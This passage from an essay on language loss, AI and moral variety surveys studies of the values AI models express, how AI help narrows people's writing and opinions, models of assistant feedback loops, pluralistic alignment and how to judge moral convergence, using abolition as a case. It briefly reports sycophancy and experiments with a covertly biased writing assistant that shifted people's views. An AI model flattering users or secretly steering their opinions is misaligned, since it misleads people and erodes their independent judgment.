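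The evidence that languages carry distinct values is weaker. Keith Chen (2013) found that people save more if their language lets them talk about the future in the present tense, as German does. But the association weakened when Chen, Seán Roberts and James Winters (2015) accounted for related languages often belonging to related cultures. Albert Costa and colleagues (2014) asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to save five others. About 20% said yes in their native language and 33% in a foreign one. The effect appeared across several pairs of languages, so it probably comes from the emotional distance of speaking a foreign language rather than from values built into any particular language.

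People can also change language and keep their values. Most Irish people, for example, switched to English but stayed Catholic.

Some practices depend on particular words. Speakers of Dyirbal, an Aboriginal language of north-east Australia, used a separate vocabulary in the presence of certain in-laws as a mark of respect. Their English-speaking descendants can still respect their in-laws, but they cannot show it in that way. A dying language is therefore a warning that a value system may be at risk, but it does not prove that the system is dying.

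### Skills lost on an island

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's roughly 4,000 inhabitants had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools and ate fish but stopped doing both several thousand years ago.

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population was too small to maintain its skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger population produces more of these improvements. Average skill changes in each generation by

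Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of people, α is how far learners typically fall short of the expert, and β is how much their results vary. If α is seven times β, maintaining the skill takes about 620 people. A harder skill, for which α is nine times β, takes about 4,550. A population of 4,000 could keep the first skill but would gradually lose the second, even if every learner tried to preserve it.

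Dwight Read (2006) replied that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on the risks in their environment than on the size of their population. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that neither the models nor the archaeology establishes a link with population size. The Tasmanians may have found other tools and foods that served them better. In Henrich's favour, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) found that larger populations on Pacific islands had more kinds of fishing tools.

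Tasmania is one case, and its cause is disputed, so it isn't conclusive. If Henrich is right, though, the farming village of 300 might be large enough to preserve simple practices but too small to preserve difficult ones, unless it kept learning from outsiders.

### Whether speakers should keep their languages

In 1992 the journal *Language* published a set of essays by Ken Hale, Michael Krauss and colleagues that urged linguists to act against language loss. Krauss warned that 90% of languages could be dead or doomed within a century, and wanted linguists to document them and help communities keep them. Hale described Damin, a special vocabulary that initiated men used on Mornington Island in Australia. It had only a couple of hundred words, but their meanings were so abstract that speakers could combine them to express almost anything. Men stopped learning it after missionaries suppressed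 the initiation ceremonies, though Hale pointed out that most of the people responsible never knew Damin existed.

The phonetician Peter Ladefoged answered in the same journal later that year. He thought it paternalistic for linguists to assume they knew what was best for a community. He argued that some governments had good reasons to promote a common language over tribal ones, and that some speakers were content to change. He recalled a man in Kenya who spoke Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers, and whose teenage sons spoke only Swahili. The man was proud that his sons had been to school, and Ladefoged didn't feel entitled to call him wrong.

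Nancy Dorian replied to Ladefoged in 1993 that people often abandon a language because the surrounding society has made it a burden, and that their grandchildren may regret a loss they had no say in. Her reply weakens his argument where such pressure exists, but it doesn't show that the Dahalo speaker was mistaken about his own sons.

Ladefoged's objection also applies to preserving value systems as a hedge. Everyone might benefit from keeping a rare way of life available, while the few people who live it bear the burden. It would be unfair to deny their children schooling in order to insure everyone else. But families often don't have to choose between schooling and their own language, because a child can learn two languages. Bromham and colleagues cite research showing that bilingual education typically improves results overall without reducing fluency in the national language. Outsiders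 who want the hedge could pay for bilingual schools and leave families free to refuse them.

### What revivals bring back

Hebrew is the most successful language revival. It had gone without native speakers for well over a thousand years, but Jews had never stopped praying, studying and writing in it. From the 1880s, Jewish immigrants to Palestine also needed a common language because they had many different mother tongues. The revived language took some of its sounds and sentence patterns from Yiddish and other European languages, and the linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann considers it a hybrid. The revival also didn't restore the ancient way of life. For example, modern speakers can read the Bible's instructions for animal sacrifice in the original, but their society doesn't follow them.

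The Māori language never lost all its speakers, but by the 1970s few children were learning it. In 1982 Māori communities opened the first "language nests", where fluent elders looked after small children and spoke only Māori to them. The method depended on those elders still being alive. More than 200,000 New Zealanders can now hold a conversation in Māori, though only about a fifth of Māori people can.

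Wampanoag, an Indigenous language of Massachusetts, had had no speakers for about 150 years when Jessie Little Doe Baird began to revive it in 1993. She studied with the linguist Kenneth Hale at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her daughter became the first native speaker in generations. The surviving records were unusually rich, including a complete Bible that missionaries printed in 1663 and letters, wills and deeds written by Wampanoag people. Baird used related languages to fill the gaps. But nobody could learn from the records how the last speakers told jokes or comforted a child, and the longest surviving text is the missionaries' Bible, a translation.

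Cornish shows how small a revival can be. UNESCO once listed it as extinct but reclassified it in 2010, and the 2021 census counted 563 people who used it as their main language, according to Jago News' *বিশ্বে সবচেয়ে বিপন্ন ভাষাগুলো কোথায়?*.

These languages all had good records or living speakers, and descendants who wanted to revive them. Many other languages won't have these advantages. Bromham and colleagues expect 1,500 or more languages to no longer be spoken by 2100, and about a third of those have little or no documentation. A value system may be even harder to revive from an archive. Minutes from the farming village's meetings would preserve its rule that everyone must agree, but a newcomer would learn how to persuade a stubborn neighbour mainly by watching people do it.

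### What AI can do for a small language

AI could make language documentation much faster by helping linguists transcribe recordings that would otherwise take years. In 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a speech-recognition system that can transcribe more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no earlier system covered.

Governments are also planning for this kind of technology. EIN Presswire's *Accelerating action for Indigenous languages* reports that the UN's International Decade of Indigenous Languages has produced 21 action plans, many of which make digital inclusion central to revival, though plans aren't evidence that more children are learning the languages. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has already built speech recognition from recordings its community supplied, and it keeps control of the data so that outside companies can't use it without permission.

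Machine translation can damage a small language. Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review (2025) that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all the articles in the Greenlandic Wikipedia, often with machine translation that produced nonsense. Its administrator asked for the site to be closed. AI developers train their models on Wikipedia, so these errors can reappear in later models' translations, and a language with little other text online has few good examples to outweigh them.

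If AI assistants work best in the most widely spoken languages, families may have another reason to switch to one. A model trained on recordings of the last elders who spoke a language could keep talking to learners after the elders died, but nobody would be left to correct any mistakes it made.

### How new variety appears

People create languages as well as lose them. Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026) describes a model by Damian Blasi and colleagues, who estimate that people spoke roughly 4,500 to 6,200 languages 12,000 years ago. In their model, the number grew with the human population and peaked between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago, before large states and empires spread their own languages. KSL's *Study documents a precipitous decline in the number of languages* puts the peak at 30,000 to more than 75,000. About 7,500 are spoken today, which would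 be a net loss of 75–90%, most of it unrecorded.

These figures come from assumptions about population and group size, because there is hardly any direct evidence. But if the broad pattern is right, the surviving languages are a poor sample of what people once spoke. Blasi argues that a feature of language may be common today only because the populations that used it expanded. Moral beliefs could have spread the same way, so their survival is weak evidence that they are right.

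*Nonlinear diversification rates of linguistic phylogenies over the Holocene* estimates that languages have diversified at about 0.1% a year, which doubles their number in roughly 700 years. At that rate, 7,000 languages would produce about seven new ones a year, while Bromham and colleagues cite estimates that the world loses between four and twelve. The comparison is too optimistic because the rate comes from surviving language families, and from periods when no roads, national schools or broadcasting kept groups from drifting apart.

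New languages can still appear quickly. Deaf children who met at new schools in Nicaragua in the late 1970s and 1980s created a sign language within a few years, and younger pupils made its grammar richer. Alberto Acerbi, an anthropologist quoted in *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), says that new small-scale cultures also keep emerging, even as the number of languages falls.

New variety doesn't replace what people have lost. Latin developed into French, Spanish and Italian, but none of them restored Etruscan, which Latin had displaced. Latin split into separate languages only after the western Roman Empire fell and its regions had less contact with each other. A power that used AI to avoid collapse might never give its subjects the chance to diverge in this way.

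## Whether a few shared AI models are narrowing human values

Hundreds of millions of people already ask the same few AI models for advice and let them draft their messages, so these models could spread values. The fear is *homogenization*, a decline in the differences between people's or communities' values or expression, whatever its cause. The extreme result would be a *value monoculture*, in which nearly everyone gets their values from one source or from the same few systems.

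A few shared AI models would narrow human values only if the models favoured similar values, people adopted those values, and the change spread through whole populations and lasted. Researchers know a fair amount about the models and about what people write with them. They know much less about how using the models changes what people think, and they have only theory about whether such a change could be permanent.

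### The values that models express

In June 2026 The Economist gave questions from the World Values Survey to 25 leading AI models and placed the answers on Inglehart and Welzel's map of national cultures. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), all but one of the models fell in the self-expression half of the map. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went further in that direction than Sweden. The exception was Talkie, whose makers trained it only on texts published before 1931. Its answers were more conservative, but still less traditional than those of Latin American and African countries, whose values none of the models reflected.

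The models were just as unusual on religion and tradition. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* reports that DeepSeek was the most secular model and popular GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular nation. The models were often more extreme than the average respondent in every country surveyed, so they aren't simply averaging humanity's views.

But models that lean the same way can still differ widely. In *AI Worldviews*, a commentary on the same test, the technology investor Tunguz (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had nearly identical results, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same company, were at opposite ends of the scale from traditional to secular. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more traditional than most, and no other model's results were close to its own.

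Any one model's position on the map may also be less reliable than it looks. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels on two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change which one a model preferred. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between models. But quirks of wording seem unlikely to push 24 out of 25 models to the same side of the map, so the shared lean is probably real, at least for questionnaires in English.

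Models might preserve more variety if they answered differently in different languages. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (2026) reports a test of this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli asked the model whether acts such as divorce, tax cheating and political violence can be justified, using the languages that interviewers had used in each country. They asked each question ten times and compared the average with the population's answers.

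The model's answers varied between languages, but the variation didn't follow the differences between peoples. Its answers matched the population's best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The moral distance between Western countries and the rest was smaller in the model's answers than in people's own, while distances within each group were about the same or slightly larger. The model condemned bribery and tax cheating in nearly every language, and its answers on abortion, divorce and homosexuality clustered around the Western range. Its answers on political violence were more spread out than people's own. Part of the lost variety comes from the method, because a test that changes only the language can hardly distinguish Spanish-speaking countries such as Mexico and Argentina. The results also cover only one, fairly old model.

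Whatever values a model leans towards, it may also describe other people's values inaccurately. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with the answers of 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies and least accurate for the Middle East. The full study appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. According to Dolan's (2026) account of it, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the models overestimated the moral concerns of people in countries such as Canada and Australia and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The pattern remained when the team collected new data from 4,666 people in nine countries and questioned the models in the local languages.

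*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) similarly found that models flattened moral differences across 19 cultural contexts, and that larger models were not consistently better. These errors could make it harder for people to learn from other ways of life, as Mill hoped they could. Someone who asks a chatbot what Moroccans care about, and never meets any, may mostly learn the assumptions about them in the chatbot's training text.

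### Whether more developers would bring more variety

If one company's model favors certain values, the obvious hedge is to have more companies build models, preferably in countries with different values. China is the best test of this hedge so far, because its government requires domestic models to reflect socialist values.

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models a 36-statement moral questionnaire and 19 questions from the World Values Survey. They ran each survey 20 times per condition and compared the results with human answers, from about 1,000 people for the questionnaire and about 5,200 for the World Values Survey questions. Roughly half of these people were Chinese and half American. Their similarity measure is 1 if a model and a person rank the items in the same pattern and 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

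On both surveys, all 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking the questions in the respondents' language raised the models' similarity to them by about 0.04, and telling the model that it had their nationality raised it by about as much. The moral questionnaire gives weaker evidence, because even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, though the models' answers were closer to Americans by a much larger margin.

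Shared training text is one likely cause. Tunguz notes that 46% of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use for training, is in English. Developers adjust their models after this first stage of training, and some choose similar principles. Anthropic, for example, draws on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The distance between the two DeepSeek models suggests that these later choices can make a large difference, and the example of Talkie suggests that the choice of text can too. Companies can therefore build unusual models, but most apparently don't.

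Models from different countries differ on subjects that matter to their governments. Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă* reports that some Chinese models avoid or limit answers about Taiwan's independence and the Tiananmen Square protests, while many still give fairly progressive answers on same-sex marriage and gun control. *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business magazine Profil, describes research in which GigaChat and YandexGPT, which their developers align in Russia, reproduced the Russian context more accurately than other models did. Even in that research, the language of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did.

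Government influence on AI models has both benefits and drawbacks for someone hedging against value error. Mediafax also mentions a study in Nature in which models' answers stayed closer to official positions in countries with little press freedom. If every state had a model that repeated the state's official positions, values might differ more between countries and less within them. Dissenters would then lose a source of outside opinions.

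Models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

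Suppose someone consults three AI advisers, each of which is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If there is instead a 50% chance that a shared flaw makes them either all right or all wrong, as in the earlier example of 20 value systems, and their errors are otherwise independent, all three are wrong 10.4% of the time.

Kim and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they did not measure how often models share moral errors. But errors about facts and errors about values can enter models through the same text and training methods, so 25 models may not amount to 25 independent opinions.

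### What happens to people's writing

The most direct evidence that AI changes the values people express comes from *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2025), an experiment with 465 people from India and the United States. Participants wrote comments on homophobic and Islamophobic online threads, and reviewed both human-written comments and versions that an AI had rewritten to be more constructive. The AI systematically weakened conservative values and strengthened others, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). Readers who opposed same-sex marriage or Islam felt the human-written comments matched their values better, whereas readers who supported gay people or Muslims preferred the AI's versions.

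The request itself may explain some of this, since a constructive reply to a hateful thread will often sound kinder. A person could also consider the change an improvement. But when a conservative asks for help with tone and the content changes too, they lose part of what they meant to say, and other readers see fewer conservative arguments than people meant to make.

Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) studied a subtler kind of help, the suggestions that appear as someone types. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to draft an email asking their boss for leave. Only some had AI suggestions. Writing became more alike within each country when people used the suggestions, and the Indians' phrasing moved towards the Americans'. Descriptions of Diwali became generic and lost much of their detail.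 The tasks were short, so the experiment doesn't show whether the suggestions changed how people later wrote without them.

Similar effects appear in creative work. Emily Wenger of Duke University compared 22 AI models with 102 people on tests of divergent thinking, which reward unusual ideas. A typical AI idea was more original than a typical human one, but the models' ideas resembled one another more than the people's did. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found the same trade-off in an experiment with nearly 300 writers of short stories. Readers rated stories as more creative if the writer had received ideas from an AI, but those stories were also more alike. Each writer gained from the help and so had a reason to accept it, even though it made the collection less varied. The same problem arises in the valley where each family has a reason to stop passing on the local language.

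刘 describes an observational study of more than 400,000 scientific articles, which found that after ChatGPT's release, authors published more and their articles became more similar in content and style. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT causing these changes, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as researchers rushing into the same fashionable subjects.

Together, these studies make a good case that AI help narrows what people write. All but the first are mainly about style and ideas.

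### What happens to people's opinions

People may start to believe what an AI helps them write. Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to favour one side. People with an assistant were more likely to argue for the favoured side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had also moved towards it. Naaman's group later ran two experiments with 2,582 people on topics including the death penalty, and found that warning participants about the assistant's bias didn't prevent the effect. According to 刘, surveys still showed the influence weeks later.

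In these experiments the researchers gave the assistant a definite opinion on one question. An ordinary assistant leans less openly, and on many questions. It might therefore influence each opinion less, but people may use it every day for years. No experiment has lasted long enough to show whether the influence builds up or wears off. The evidence on deliberate AI persuasion is mixed. The policy opinions that Hackenburg and colleagues changed had mostly reverted within months, while other researchers found that conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months.

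An AI can also shift people's opinions without making them more alike. Suppose two communities rate the importance of obedience at 2 and 8 out of 10. If an AI raised both ratings by 1, the gap would still be 6. If it moved each rating a tenth of the way towards the AI's own rating of 9, the ratings would become 2.7 and 8.1, and the gap would fall to 5.4. Experiments with opinionated assistants show that people's views move towards the assistant's, but researchers would have to measure whole populations over time to learn whether their values are converging. Nobody has yet done this in a way that separates the effect of AI from other influences.

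Many assistants also agree with their users too readily, because developers train them partly on people's approval. This tendency, called *sycophancy*, works against homogenization, since a flattering assistant would agree with both a communist and a libertarian. It could preserve the differences between people while making it harder for them to discover their mistakes.

### How feedback could make a change last

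Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use mathematics to explore what might happen over longer periods. The three, who work at Google DeepMind, imagine a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values. At each step a person's values, V, change as follows:

change in V = w_soc × (N − V) + α × (M − V) + w_learn × (E − V) + a small random change

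N is the average of the values held by that person's neighbours. M is the assistant's record of the person's values, which moves towards V at a rate λ. E stands for the values best suited to the person's surroundings, and experience pulls the person towards these values. The other three symbols are the strengths of the pulls from neighbours, the assistant and experience.

Because the assistant learns from what its user used to think, it holds the user back when circumstances change. If one person's surroundings change at a steady speed, that person's values eventually trail behind them by

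(α + λ) / (λ × w_learn)

steps. At the standard settings, where α and λ are both 0.1 and w_learn is 0.05, the lag is 40 steps. Without the assistant's influence it would be 20. An assistant that learned five times as fast would reduce the lag to 24.

A sudden change causes more trouble. In one simulation, a population strongly influenced by its assistants stayed badly adapted long after the shock, while a weakly influenced one soon recovered. The simulated people kept relying on the assistants because they based their trust on how closely an assistant's values matched their own, and both sets of values were out of date in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

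Their result about variety concerns what they call *normative mode collapse*, in which groups with different values converge on an average that may suit none of them. The smallest example has two people who influence each other, one in surroundings where the best value is +1 and the other in surroundings where it is −1. Their values settle at plus and minus

w_learn / (w_learn + 2 × w_soc)

If their influence on each other is a tenth as strong as the pull of experience, they end up at about +0.83 and −0.83. If it is equally strong, they end up at +0.33 and −0.33, and if it is ten times as strong, they end up nearly identical, at +0.05 and −0.05. In a larger connected population, as social influence grows without limit, everyone's values approach the average of what would suit each person.

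This collapse doesn't depend on AI. By the time people's values have settled, each assistant matches its user (M equals V), so its pull is zero. Until then, an assistant that mirrors its own user should slow the convergence, because it pulls each person toward their own past values. AI could still contribute indirectly, such as by connecting people more closely or by giving them answers they would otherwise have learned from experience.

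Shared models bring another danger, which Tomašev and colleagues explore in an extension. A developer can train its models to follow a constitution, a document that sets out the values they should have. This pulls every user towards the same point. Unlike a personal assistant's pull, this one doesn't fade as the assistant learns about its user. In a simple version with no social influence, suppose the constitution's value is 0.5 and it pulls as strongly as experience does. The two people settle at 0.75 and −0.25, so the gap between them halves from 2 to 1. Today's standardised models are probably closer to this case than to a set of perfectly personal assistants.

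The loss is not permanent in either case. If social influence or the constitution's pull weakened, the two people's different surroundings would make their values diverge again. A permanent loss would require the surroundings to change as well, as when a village that has adopted the city's values closes its own school. A further extension partly models this by letting institutions follow the population's average values. If institutions respond as fast as individuals learn, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. Adding assistants at the standard settings reduces that fraction from half to a third. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. It makes mistakes slower to correct, but it does not lock in society's values, because they still change.

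The mathematics is sound, but the numbers don't come from data about real people. In the simulations, everyone has an assistant, all users and assistants respond with the same strength, and no new generation replaces the old one. People never move away from an opinion in reaction to it. The simulations also measure success by how well values fit their surroundings, and as with Hanson's surviving cultures, a value can fit and still be wrong. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a society might drift towards something harmful, such as weaker protection of human rights, and that assistants could then protect people by holding them to their older values.

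This causes a problem for the proposed remedy, an assistant that reduces its influence on a user who falls behind. To tell when a user has fallen behind, the assistant needs an estimate of where that user ought to be. A developer that supplied the estimate would be deciding which new values people should adopt, and an error in it would affect every user.

### Reasons to expect less narrowing

AI can also produce ideas that nobody has had. Alwin de Rooij, a creativity researcher at Tilburg University, argues that models can draw people into mediocre ideas but can also lead them away from their habits of thought. 刘 gives the example of combining models with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and build on the most promising. Such systems have found algorithms and game strategies that no human had imagined. A computer can check whether an algorithm is faster or a strategy wins,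 but there is no comparable test for a new moral idea. AI might invent many moral ideas by recombining old traditions, but people would have to test them by trying to live by them.

People also want to be distinctive. Some writers now avoid words and sentence patterns that readers associate with AI, and this reaction may grow stronger as AI text becomes more common. It will probably protect style better than values, because a writer can remove the phrases that sound like a chatbot and still keep the chatbot's argument.

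But the difference between style and values also counts against the more alarming readings of the evidence. Many of the experiments measure similarity between texts, and texts could become less varied while every community's way of life stayed intact. An Indian whose account of Diwali sounds American may celebrate it as before, just as most Irish people stayed Catholic after they switched to English. The worry is greater when a tradition passes to the next generation through such writing, for example in school lessons or sermons.

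History is also somewhat reassuring. National values moved apart on average between 1981 and 2022, although people in many countries watched the same films throughout that period and used the same social networks for much of it. Exposure to a common source evidently doesn't necessarily make values converge. But chatbots, unlike films, can answer people's objections and help them write personal letters, and nearly all of the surveys behind this finding took place before chatbots were widely available. Later rounds should be more informative, especially if they ask people how much they use AI.

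### Models that allow for disagreement

Developers could also try to build models that leave more room for disagreement, which researchers call *pluralistic alignment*. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms. An *Overton* pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public will accept. A *steerable* model can answer from whichever perspective a user chooses. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If 60% of a country supports euthanasia, the model supports it in 60% of its answers, whereas an ordinary model might support it every time.

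Current models do poorly on the first form. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) asked 1,209 Americans whether eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. On a scale where 1 means that people with every distinct viewpoint felt represented, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Mediafax reports that in a Washington Post test, OpenAI's models most often gave answers close to the Democratic Party's positions, while Claude and Gemini more often presented arguments from several sides.

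Results for steering are better but uneven. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an evaluation across 107 countries in which telling a model which culture to answer from reduced its bias for 71–81% of them. Haslett and colleagues found only a small effect when they told models that they were Chinese. One reason may be the errors that Zewail and colleagues found, since a model can't represent people well if it gets their values wrong.

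Ordinary training seems to make matters worse for the distributional form. Sorensen and colleagues found that models generally matched the spread of people's survey answers less closely after developers had aligned them with human preferences. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study of 15,000 people in five countries whose preferences varied much more than the models' responses. Developers could change what they reward. 刘 describes DARLING, a method that trains models to give answers that are varied as well as good, though varied answers need not reflect the values of any actual community.

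Each form of pluralism would help different people. Overton pluralism exposes users to rival views, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a developer in 1800 might have left out the abolition of slavery. Steering lets a community keep its own outlook, as Leibo and colleagues want, but its members may never hear another. A distributional model does little for very small groups. If the farming village of 300 belonged to a country of 60 million, such a model would give the villagers' view about once in 200,000 answers, so they would do better with a model they could steer.

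## How to tell moral convergence from harmful homogenization

Suppose half of a country approves of assisted dying and half opposes it, and twenty years later 95% approve. The effective number of views has fallen from 2 to about 1.1 (at q = 2). It would fall by the same amount whether opponents were persuaded by better arguments, or the government jailed the most outspoken and the rest learned to give the safe answer. *Moral convergence* is agreement that people reach by responding to good reasons rather than to pressure, incentives or shared defaults. Measuring variety alone cannot identify it, so anyone worried about homogenization also has to find out how people came to agree.

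### Judging a change by how it happened

Asking whether the winning view is right is an unreliable test, because people tend to see whichever values won as progress. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging the process that produced the change instead. She argues that if people changed their norms through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new norms are better.

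Anderson compares this with medicine, where researchers hide which patients are getting the real drug because doctors and patients tend to see the results they hope for. She thinks moral inquiry needs similar precautions, mainly against powerful people's habit of mistaking what they want for what is right. In a podcast interview, Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says conclusions people reach with such precautions deserve more confidence but aren't necessarily true.

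Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, distinguish a change that merely makes things better from moral progress "in the robust sense", which requires people to use or improve moral capacities such as sympathy and reasoning. The Roman emperor Caracalla made things better in AD 212 by extending citizenship to the empire's free men, but he may only have wanted more taxpayers and soldiers. The fall in Europe's murder rate is harder to classify. It may have begun because kings punished killers and trade made peace profitable, yet many people now refrain from murder because they think it wrong. People can therefore come to believe in a norm that they first followed for other reasons.

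Philosophers also debate *debunking explanations*, which undermine a belief by showing where it came from. Richard Joyce (2006) imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns that their belief came from this pill should stop trusting the belief until they have checked it. The belief is true, but the pill would have produced it whoever had won. Similarly, if a society accepts a norm only because of threats or bribes, the norm may be right, but the agreement is no evidence for it.

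### Signs that people have learned something

Agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently. Suppose a moral claim has a 50% chance of being right, and a community will accept it 80% of the time if it is right and 40% if it is wrong. One community's acceptance raises the chance to 67%, and acceptance by three independent communities raises it to 89%. If two of the three copied the third, the chance stays at 67%. But independent communities can still share a bias. Societies on several continents took up slavery without copying one another, because powerful people everywhere stood to gain from it.

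It also matters whether people came to agree because of reasons, since a threat, a reward or a default could usually have produced the opposite view just as well. This is hard to establish because most changes have mixed causes, and pressure may be what makes people consider the reasons. Anderson points out that American segregationists were willing to talk indefinitely while nothing changed. Boycotts and street protests made them take the arguments seriously.

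If fear or reward keeps a view in place, support should fall when the pressure ends, so lasting support is a good sign. However, children who grow up after a rival way of life has vanished may keep the winning view only because they have never met another. Genuine moral gains can also collapse. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality, which extends concern beyond one's own group, a "luxury good" because they expect it to be widespread and stable only where people are fairly safe and prosperous. If danger returns, or leaders convince people that it has, concern for outsiders may shrink even though nobody has refuted the case for it.

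Silence can look like agreement, so another good sign is that dissenters can speak safely and others answer them. Philip Kitcher sets a higher standard in his recent theory of moral progress. As *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) explains, his ideal conversation includes everyone a decision might affect, and all of them know the relevant facts and treat one another with sympathy and as equals. Even this can fail because of what Kitcher calls false consciousness. If every woman in a community has accepted that education is for men, nobody complains, and sympathetic men may conclude that nothing is wrong.

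Finally, people find it easy to believe what suits them, so a conclusion is less likely to be self-serving if those who accept it must give something up. But people also make sacrifices for cruel customs. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* describes Chinese parents who bound their daughters' feet despite knowing that it was cruel, because their community expected it. And victims usually gain when others recognise a wrong. A slave who condemns slavery is no less credible for wanting to be free, so sacrifice should count as evidence mainly when judging the people who benefit from the existing arrangement.

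### The abolition of slavery

Until the 1770s, only a few members of Britain's elite and clergy opposed slavery, and most of the public saw the slave trade as a necessary evil. In 1787, campaigners founded a society to end the trade. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts how they flooded the country with pamphlets, sermons and poems, petitioned Parliament and boycotted slave-grown sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery itself, in most of the empire, in 1833.

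Anderson thinks much of the evidence against slavery came from enslaved people. American slaveholders wrote at length that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North, but slaves kept escaping north, and free workers did not go south to become slaves. Anderson thinks the principles of right and wrong are those that everyone could accept together, so she counts every escape, broken tool or revolt as evidence that slavery was wrong. People who reject her theory of morality can still accept the narrower point that the escapes refuted a factual claim slavery's defenders relied on.

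Ryrie's *The Baptist War* emphasises that resistance was also a form of pressure. At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans stopped work. The strike became a revolt, and the authorities executed hundreds of people. Parliament voted for abolition less than two years later. The revolt showed British voters what slaves thought of slavery, but it also gave them reason to expect that keeping it would be expensive and bloody, and nobody can cleanly separate these effects.

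Tam accepts that British abolition was moral progress but doubts that it fits Anderson's account. Slaves did not take part in the British campaign as equals, and black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano were a small minority in it. Tam also argues that the British public already knew slavery was wrong. Even defenders of the slave trade in Parliament mostly avoided the moral question and talked about the economy. In her view, the campaigners succeeded by making the trade a matter of national honour, so that Britons felt they owed it to one another to give it up.

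If Tam is right, people had reached the moral conclusion before the campaign, and honour made them act on it. That doesn't undermine the conclusion, but honour is an unreliable guide, because on her account it had earlier given Britons a reason to support the trade.

The evidence that societies came to oppose slavery independently is mixed. Enslaved people in many countries resisted without help from British pamphlets, and those in Haiti had freed themselves by 1804. Governments acted much less independently. The Royal Navy seized about 1,600 slave ships, and Brazil finally suppressed the trade after British warships entered its ports in 1850 to capture more. Foreign force is a weaker explanation for why Brazil ended slavery itself in 1888, when slaves were leaving the plantations in large numbers and many Brazilians were campaigning for abolition.

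Chance also played a part. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the circumstances of the American Revolution led to the British abolition campaign. His account implies that abolition could have come much later, but the role of chance in its timing doesn't undermine the conclusion that slavery is wrong. Similarly, the discovery of penicillin depended on a contaminated dish, which is no reason to doubt that penicillin kills bacteria.

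People's willingness to bear the cost of a moral change is stronger evidence of convergence. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years, which makes self-interest a poor explanation of the policy. Parliament reduced slaveholders' losses by paying them £20 million in compensation, and it gave the freed people nothing.

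Part of the agreement also lasted after the naval patrols ended in the 1860s. When the US government stopped protecting black citizens in the South after 1877, white politicians gradually took away their votes, but they did not restore legal slavery. The world seems to have learned that nobody may own another person, but there was far less agreement that former slaves were equal to other people.

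### The Mormon Church and polygamy

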